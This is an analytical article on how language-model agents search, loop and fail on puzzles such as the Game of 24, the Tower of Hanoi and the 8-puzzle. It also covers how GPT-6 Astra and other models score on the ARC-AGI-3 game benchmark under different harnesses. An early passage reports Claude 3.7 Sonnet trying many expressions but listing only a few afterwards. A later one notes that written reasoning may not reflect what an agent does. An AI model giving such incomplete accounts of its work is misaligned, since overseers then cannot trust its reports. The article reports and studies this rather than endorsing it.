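In one trace, the model QwQ-32B had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). The model instead multiplied 12 by (13 − 8/2) and looked for a number to divide the result by, although it had already used all four. It identified the problem, tried another arrangement with the same fault, then returned to the first. It repeated this loop 90 times and ran out of tokens without answering. The model worked towards 24 throughout and identified its failures, but it kept proposing ideas that had already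 failed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also repeated a failed sum on this puzzle but then gave a correct answer, so a disorderly search can still succeed when the problem is small.

The model was prompted to give the fixed notation in its final answer, after it had finished reasoning, so it may have taken some steps that it didn't report. Lu and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet try many expressions in the Game of 24 and list only a few of them afterwards.

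They measured how performance changed with difficulty only on the permutation task, where they scored each model by the share of all valid permutations it listed. They tested six models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. As the number of permutations grew, every model eventually listed a smaller share, and the smaller models declined sooner.

### How rare omissions add up

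Lu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such errors may not show up on easy problems. An agent searches a tree in which every branch splits in two, and the target is one of the leaves at the bottom. At each split on the way to the target, the agent has a probability $q$ of not dropping the branch it needs. If the path contains $d-1$ branches, the agent reaches the target with probability $q^{d-1}$. With $m$ targets, it misses all of them with probability $(1-q^{d-1})^m$, so it finds at least one with probability

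$$1-(1-q^{d-1})^m.$$

The exponent fits a tree with $d$ levels, counting the top. The paper's text describes $d$ decisions, which would make the exponent $d$, but using $d$ would change the results only slightly. The table shows the chance of success for an agent that keeps each necessary branch 90 per cent of the time.

| Depth $d$ | One target | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | over 0.999 |
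| 20 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

The same agent would look almost perfect on shallow problems with ten solutions and almost useless on deep problems with one.

The formula treats the targets as independent, although they share branches. If two targets lie side by side at depth 20, dropping an early branch loses both, so the chance of finding at least one is about 0.15, not the 0.25 the formula gives. The formula therefore overstates how much extra solutions help, especially when they are close together.

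The formula also describes omission rather than random choice. It assumes that the agent has at least $d \times 2^d$ moves, enough to search the whole tree. If restarting were free, a blind agent with that budget could walk from the top to a random leaf at least $2^d$ times. Since there are $2^d$ leaves, it would find a single target about 63 per cent of the time at any depth. At depth 20, the agent that omits branches succeeds only 14 per cent of the time, because it never returns to a branch it has dropped. Poor results on deep problems are therefore not a sign of random search.

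### The Tower of Hanoi, one move at a time

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices directly with random ones. The models played the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves for $n$ disks, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight.

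The experiment grew out of a dispute about *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' success on such puzzles collapsed when the puzzles exceeded a certain size. Critics replied that the models lacked room to write out long solutions and that some of the puzzles were impossible. Su and colleagues avoided both problems by using the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and having their agents make one move at a time. Software blocked illegal moves, reported the new position after each move, and kept the full history of moves in the model's input.

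Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still failed as the number of disks grew, and they failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. Su and colleagues suggest that complete solutions may be easier because the models have memorised them from training data. The models would then be imitating solutions, but the experiment did not test this by changing the rules or the goal.

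When the agents failed, they also tended to loop, returning to earlier positions and making the same moves again. With eight disks, they reused an earlier continuation about 40 per cent of the time. A random player returning to a position for the first time would repeat the two moves it made before only about one time in nine, although repeats become more likely with further visits.

Su and colleagues also estimated how often the models chose each move in positions with three legal moves. They compared these choices with those of an optimal player and a random player, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this is

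$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. As the number of disks grew, the models moved further from both the optimal and the random policy.

The comparison with random choice is less reliable when a player visits each position only a few times. A player that always picks the same one of three moves has a divergence of 0.46 from the uniform distribution, but so does a random player that visits a position only once, because it has picked only one move there. The number of possible positions rises from 27 with three disks to 6,561 with eight, so a random player could appear less random on larger puzzles because it visits each position less often. Simulating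 a random player with the same number of moves would show how much this matters. The results also come from single runs.

The loops are better evidence. For example, moving the smallest disk around all three pegs returns the puzzle to the same position after three moves. A random player with three legal moves each time has a 1 in 27 chance of repeating a particular sequence of three moves, and a chance of about 1 in 200 trillion of repeating it ten times in a row. A random player also eventually leaves every loop and solves the puzzle, while an agent in a fixed loop never does.

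A fixed loop is evidence against both random search and good problem solving, because the agent strongly prefers certain moves and keeps preferring them just as strongly after they fail.

### How a model gets stuck

A strong preference for unproductive actions can come from imperfect imitation. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied repetition in open models' written reasoning on AIME math problems. They varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece of text. At zero, the software always picks the most probable piece.

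At that setting, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would have looped no more often than the original. The small model also looped much more on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent).

Pipis and colleagues explain how a model can end up repeating itself. Suppose that at a difficult step, the training examples show the right action 70 per cent of the time and a return to the start 30 per cent of the time. A model that has not learned which of five actions is right will divide the 70 per cent among them, giving each 14 per cent. Going back is then the most probable single action, so at zero temperature the model goes back every time. When the researchers trained small networks on an artificial path-finding task with these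 proportions, the networks looped at low temperatures.

Loops can also arise because a model tends to make the same error whenever it reaches a similar point. In one trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 when it made a mistake about divisibility by 11. It reached a contradiction and started over, but then made the same mistake again.

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models' answers remained longer than their teacher's. More randomness helped them escape loops but didn't make them as good as their teacher at finding the right step. Larger models within a family looped less, which is consistent with METR's finding that an agent using o1 repeated failed actions less often than one using GPT-4. These experiments show how a model can get stuck because it is too predictable, but nobody has shown that the Tower of Hanoi loops have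 the same causes.

### Do longer tasks make errors more variable?

Loops show how an agent behaves within a run, but the agent may go wrong differently each time it tries the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running the same models repeatedly on the same tasks. They divided the total error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

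Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how much results differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when it all comes from variance.

Suppose a coding agent passes a software test in 3 of 10 runs, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Its average score is 0.3, which is 0.7 below the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.49. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the incoherence is 0.21/(0.49 + 0.21) = 0.3. For a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a test that the agent never passes counts as a perfectly consistent failure, even if the agent writes different faulty code every time.

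Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and software issues, usually with at least 30 runs of each. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, but difficulty did not explain the whole pattern. When the researchers split each task's runs at the median length, the longer runs were more incoherent, although average scores were similar. This does not prove that length causes incoherence, because a run may become long after it has gone wrong.

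Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were less consistent or about equally consistent. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged. An agent that changes files or sends messages often cannot average several attempts, because it cannot undo its actions and start again.

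Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent and not to reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. But an agent can have a goal and still fail in inconsistent ways. In another experiment, they trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew larger, their consistent errors (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistent ones (variance). The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably.

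Runs can also vary widely even if the agent loops within each one, since it could fall into a different loop each time. The Tower of Hanoi experiment cannot show whether this happens, because it ran each model only once on each puzzle.

### Which failures persist in newer models

No one appears to have repeated the move-by-move Tower of Hanoi comparison with models released in 2026, but several related tests cover newer systems. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy still falls sharply once the puzzles are large enough. They take such a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to deteriorate gradually.

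Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi gives a reason to doubt this, because the success rate of a careful reasoner with a small, constant error rate would also collapse suddenly as disks are added. If each move is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect solution with $n$ disks is $p^{2^n-1}$. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, that chance falls from 77 per cent with eight disks to 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve.

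Models can fail because they lose track of a position, even when there is nothing to search for. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pushing one box along a straight corridor, where only one plan makes sense. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B did much worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. They often miscounted the corridor's length, and in long corridors they sometimes repeated the same action or reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

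External planning software helped only modestly. GPT-5-mini, the only model in this part of the experiment, had to describe the corridor to the planner. Its descriptions contained syntax errors in only 7 of 320 trials, but many gave the wrong length, so the planner's solutions fit the description but not the actual corridor.

Models can also get stuck when software lists the legal moves for them. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a 3 × 3 board. Without tools and with one attempt at each of 50 puzzles, the best model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved at most 30 per cent. It solved more when it had further attempts and feedback that included the length of the shortest solution. In another condition, software tracked the board and gave the models the previous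 move and a list of legal moves. None of the models solved any puzzle within 50 moves, and they still fell into loops.

The harness may have contributed to these loops, because an agent that sees only its previous move can't tell whether it was in the same position five moves earlier. But the Tower of Hanoi agents had the full history and still looped. A list of untried options may be more useful than a raw record, as it seemed to be on Park's maps.

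Other evidence suggests more orderly reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the number of logical steps in a planning problem, and that the model still did well when the researchers disguised the problem's structure. The paper takes both results as evidence of systematic reasoning. The result on disguised problems is stronger evidence than the growth in reasoning, because Monti and colleagues found that reasoning also grew roughly in proportion to corridor length when the models they tested gave wrong answers.

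*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) contains the clearest test of whether code helps recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had to work out the next term of a hidden logical formula from its earlier terms and 32 examples. Only one of 220 possible answers was right. The earlier terms obscured the next term's effect, so the models had to calculate the earlier terms' effects on every example and remove them. The table gives the number of correct answers.

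| Earlier terms | Sol without code | Opus without code | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused four of Sol's six failures in the last row. The ability to write and run code almost eliminated the collapse over this range.

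Another experiment with two small Qwen3 models tested whether running the code mattered. The researchers left a successful program and its output in each model's input, then asked for the next term without letting the model run any code. Accuracy was no better than chance, even after three revisions. The program did not help because the models could not reliably carry out its steps themselves.

The calculation in this task has a known method, and each problem has one correct answer. Code can carry out the method exactly and check every option on a list, but the agent still has to choose a suitable method and list the right options.

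## Can agents work out the rules of an unfamiliar game?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test how well agents learn something new. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Blind search and memorised solutions should not get a player far in such games.

### No instructions and no stated goal

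On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In the official test, the prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

According to the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers tried to keep existing knowledge from helping. They used only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals, and left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

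Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player should have learned by then. ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. It says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games only in this sense. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games.

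### Why the number of actions matters

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions, $a$, with the number $h$ that a fairly efficient person needed on a first attempt:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If the person needed 10 actions on a level and the agent needed 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 1 per cent for that level. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the person on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and then gets stuck scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15 = 10 per cent for the game.

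Squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. If an agent goes from needing three times as many actions as the person to needing the same number, its efficiency triples, but its score rises from 11 to 100 per cent. The official test also stops an agent once it has used five times the median person's actions on a level, so the agent in the 100-action example would normally run out of actions and earn nothing.

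At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April version instead uses roughly the median of the players who completed the level, which is easier to match.

Winning in few actions is strong evidence against blind search, which needs many. But it doesn't show that the agent did no searching, because the score doesn't count thinking or calculation. An agent can write a program that simulates the game, try thousands of sequences of moves in it, and then play only the best one. This works only if the program has the rules right, so an agent that wins in few actions either worked out the rules quickly or already knew something like them.

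### How likely is a lucky win?

ARC Prize tested the games with random players. It used runs of up to 50,000 steps to find levels that a player could win by accident, and runs of up to a million steps to check that random play never beat any level after the first. For a more exact figure, software mapped each level's possible states and the actions that connect them, then calculated a random player's chance of winning or put a limit on it. ARC Prize's ceiling for that chance was 1 in 10,000.

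The designers accepted that a random player might sometimes win an easy first level. On the first level of a game called ls20, the chance is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so a win there is weak evidence of a player's skill. But if a game has four more levels, each at the ceiling, a random player with one try at each would win all four about once in 10^16 games.

The ceiling applies to a player that ignores the results of its actions. An agent can do much better just by noticing which actions have no effect, without understanding the game.

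### A partly random learner wins the preview

ARC Prize held a contest in summer 2025 with six preview games, three of them hidden from the entrants. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives each agent's score, levels completed and actions taken. The last column of the table shows actions per completed level.

| Agent | Method | Score | Levels | Actions | Actions per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
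| StochasticGoose | Network that predicts which actions will change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of the states seen so far, with a learned ranking of actions | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random choice limited by rules | 2.24% | 11 | 39,881 | 3,626 |

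StochasticGoose won, although it used about six times as many actions per level as Fluxonian, the best entry that used a language model. The comparison is rough, because the totals include actions on levels the agents never finished, and StochasticGoose got further into the games. Fluxonian completed fewer than half as many levels as GuidedRandomAgent but scored more than three times as high, because the score rewards efficiency.

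In the game vc33, the agent StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing, then learned which parts of the screen responded and concentrated on those. Feedback guided its search, but only toward clicks that changed something, so it still relied on chance to win. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by random search and took this into account when designing the rest.

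Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, later switched to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The team won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition with this model (ARC Prize, 2026).

### Under 1 per cent at launch

When the full benchmark came out, the best commercial models all scored below 1 per cent on the semi-private games. In the paper's April version, whose figures differ slightly from those at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7 per cent. These models were therefore failing, or wasting many actions, even on introductory levels.

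An inability to read the grid does not fully explain the agents' failures. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and tested the harnesses on the other public games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run code to look up and analyse its earlier actions. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On BP35, the same model scored 0 with or without the harness.

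*ARC-AGI-3* treats this contrast as evidence that harnesses built for known games do not carry over to unknown ones. The example does not fit that conclusion well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had used, and the Duke harness apparently carried over to one of them but not the other. In TR87, the model may have lacked a way to use its own history.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

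The recorded reasoning shows more about these failures than the scores do. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote down the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent.

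Most often, a model saw what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could use. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified which action turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another action apply paint. It never combined the two, and it scored 0. It lacked a world model, an account of how actions affect the game, good enough to predict new outcomes.

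Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, where the player has to carry a symbol that matches another object, as the arcade game Breakout. In other cases, models saw Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban and spent their actions testing rules from those games. We would expect this in an unfamiliar environment if models rely on imitation. An analogy can be a useful first guess, as it often is for people, but these models chose what to try based on a slight visual resemblance and kept to the analogy when the results didn't fit.

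Winning a level did not always mean that the model had worked out its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using a wrong rule, that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. Success on later levels, where the same rule has to work in new circumstances, is therefore much better evidence of learning than one quick win.

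GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities than Opus 4.7 and was more likely to mention the right one, but less likely to act on it. In ar25, a game about reflections, it noticed the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early and confidently on one theory, often a false one, whereas Krechevsky's rats gave up a hypothesis once it had failed.

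GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which the model had to describe its thinking more explicitly. Those descriptions may not match how it played in the standard test. OpenAI later argued that much of the confusion it saw in a newer model's replays came from the test harness, which made the model restart its reasoning after every action.

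### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's own harness, which it now calls the Standard harness. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
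| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, not the maximum. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in some games the model translated the problem into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the higher score to stronger logical reasoning.

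Squaring the score exaggerates the increases, but it cannot explain a rise from under 1 to over 60 per cent. Agents are limited to five times the median person's actions, and an agent that completed every level just before that limit would score only about 4 per cent. Astra must have completed many levels in far fewer actions than the limit allowed.

### The same model with a better memory

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model's best scores on these games were 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for handling long conversations.

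The difference is in what information the model keeps as it plays. OpenAI had raised this issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the company expected. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, replaced older material with a summary instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

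The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. This comparison does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better player, because its score came from the easier public games and a different harness.

For Astra, ARC Prize tested both harnesses on the same semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

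| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results are a partial test of how much an agent's history matters, since the model and the games stayed the same. With its history preserved, Astra finished almost everything at any setting. Without it, Astra depended heavily on reasoning at length before each action, perhaps because it had to work out the game again each time. Extra computation cannot explain the advantage of the Provider Adapter harness, because its runs at maximum effort cost about a third less.

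The gap seems to come mainly from games that Astra failed to finish in the Standard harness, not from slower play. Across the public and semi-private games and all six settings, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and setting in both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at every setting, that is about a third of the 480 combinations. Astra solved nearly all the combinations in the Provider Adapter harness, so it must have left about two-thirds unfinished in the Standard harness.

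But the harnesses differ in more than one way. The Provider Adapter harness preserves private reasoning and compacts long conversations, while the Standard harness relies on notes that the model chooses to keep. OpenAI reported a score only for the two settings together, so its experiment does not separate their effects either. The Standard harness takes away information, and it also puts OpenAI's models in a situation they were not trained for, because OpenAI trains them with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation. Either could lower the score.

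The results with no reasoning effort suggest that private reasoning does not fully explain the improvement. At that setting, the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. If the setting turns private reasoning off, the harness had none to preserve, so much of the improvement would have come from keeping a fuller record of the game, including the model's visible replies. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. It may have put more of its thinking into visible notes, which the harness kept, but ARC Prize does not explain this result.

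A more direct test would be to give Astra a complete record with some of the game's responses altered. If it was learning the rules from its history, it should infer the wrong rules from the altered responses.

### Which score should count?

The harness affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score of 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5, but the two older models played in the Standard harness and Astra did not. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

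François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses built for these games or containing knowledge of their format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, though he acknowledges they may make comparisons between companies less even. ARC Prize now reports results from both a Standard harness, for comparing models under the same conditions, and a Provider Adapter harness, which is closer to how customers use them.

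The higher score is probably more relevant to whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game. A human tester remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, and nobody would expect her to learn well if she forgot it after every move. The lower score shows how well a model handles the useful but separate skill of deciding what to write down for itself.

### Fewer actions than people

In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with people who had understood the game well enough to complete it.

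ARC Prize found that frontier models tended either to fail or, once they had grasped the mechanics, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected that models would still need far more exploration than people even after they began to complete the games.

These results rule out blind search for Astra in this harness, and they make it unlikely that Astra relied on the kind of partly random learning that won the preview. They do not show that Astra explores better than people in general. The human testers had no special experience with puzzles, and most of their attempts lasted only a few minutes. Astra could calculate without limit between moves, and a player who plans for longer usually wastes fewer moves.

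### Notes and programs as world models

In the Standard harness, Astra recorded what it had worked out about each game in a compact notation that it invented for that game. Its notes covered where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In a game about adjustable coloured mechanisms, it wrote the ordered plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs stand for colours. Another note gave the screen coordinates of the control for each operation.

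Earlier experiments showed that an agent's written reasoning can have little effect on what it does, so intelligent-looking notes are not enough to show that it worked out the rules. Astra's notes are better evidence because it relied on them to carry information from turn to turn, but ARC Prize did not report the effect of removing or altering them. The notes also show only what Astra wrote down. Checking whether its network contains a map of the game would take other methods.

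Programs provide a stricter test because anyone can run them and compare their predictions with the game. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for guards that move. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. A person might investigate an unfamiliar machine in a similar way, starting with an explanation of the parts they understand and extending it when something new appears. Both the model and its tools contributed to the result, and the human testers had no such tools.

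*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. The paper reports scores on the public games of 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changes to the models' weights. These scores are self-reported, and the team reran games that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result.

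Several systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* use similar checks. Tycho, which reports 100 per cent on the public games, tries to disprove its world model before planning with it. Retrodict doesn't let the agent use more actions on a proposed rule until the rule accounts for everything the agent has already seen. Such checks can catch a rule that contradicts past observations, but they may miss one that happens to fit so far, such as Opus 4.7's theory about clicking in ka59. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that an agent in an unknown game generally cannot fully verify its model.

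High scores on the public games are weak evidence of learning, though, because developers can study those games. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that replays human moves and scores 100 per cent on all of them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, which describes a system of this type, acknowledges that only private games can show whether the system's tools are general or have adapted to the public games. It also reports that the system could write useful models of a game but was not yet reliable at exploring or at comparing alternative explanations.

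Programs suit these games particularly well because the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. An agent would find it harder to write such a program for a workplace where people act at the same time as the agent and disagree about what counts as success.

### Had the models practised on similar games?

Astra's results could also come from training on many games like these. Astra would then have recognised the mechanics instead of discovering them. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on similar ones.

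ARC Prize takes this possibility seriously because it believes something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a model works out how to transform coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate new tasks of this type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of these tasks would cover most of what a private test could contain. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC tasks use for those numbers. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not whether the developer intended it to.

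ARC-AGI-3's designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones to make practice less useful. But the format has been public since the preview in July 2025, so developers have had time to prepare. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 improved so much.

Guanghan Ning, who maintains Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, found some evidence that Opus 5 had been trained on similar games. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it could not have learned them by exploring. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his benchmark results can't show what data Anthropic used.

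Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one poor result could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. The Decoder reports that Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Training aimed at this kind of game may explain part of the rise but not all of it.

OpenAI's statements do not settle the question for Astra. OpenAI says in its launch announcement that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this concerns the harness, not the training data. OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have memorised that game, but it could have known a great deal about the original and similar games.

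Critics have mostly questioned how OpenAI tests its models. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, accuse it of "benchmaxxing", their term for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five published scores after the launch. Selective testing could inflate a close result, but it is a poor explanation for Astra's score in the Provider Adapter harness, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

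The difference between the harnesses is some evidence that Astra did not rely only on recognising games from training. It had the same knowledge from training in both harnesses, but at low effort it scored 17.5 per cent in one and 98.0 per cent in the other, so that knowledge was not enough without a good record of the current game. Training could still have given Astra a list of likely mechanics and the habit of testing them. In that case it would have learned this game's rules during the task, but by a method it had already practised.

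Astra's small number of actions does not show whether it learned quickly or was already familiar with the game, because both reduce the need to explore. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions that a player who already knows the rules would need. If Astra often came close to this minimum on first levels, it would have had almost no moves left to work out the rules, which would point towards recognition. Another test would be to change what a control does partway through a game without changing its appearance. An agent that had only recognised the game would keep using the old rule, while one that was learning would revise the rule when its prediction failed.

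## How much is copied from human problem solving?

An agent that fixes a bug on its first attempt may have worked out the fix itself, or it may have imitated something from its training, such as the exact fix, a standard routine for finding such bugs, or a habit of checking its work. These kinds of imitation leave the agent with very different amounts to work out for itself.

| What the agent copies | Example | Evidence for it | What it still has to find out |
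|---|---|---|---|
| A solution | The lines that fixed a known bug | It can write the lines without seeing the code, and does worse when the same problem looks unfamiliar | Almost nothing |
| A procedure | Reproduce the error, trace it to a line, change that line, rerun the tests | Training documents that show the procedure affect its answers to many problems of that kind | The facts of the case |
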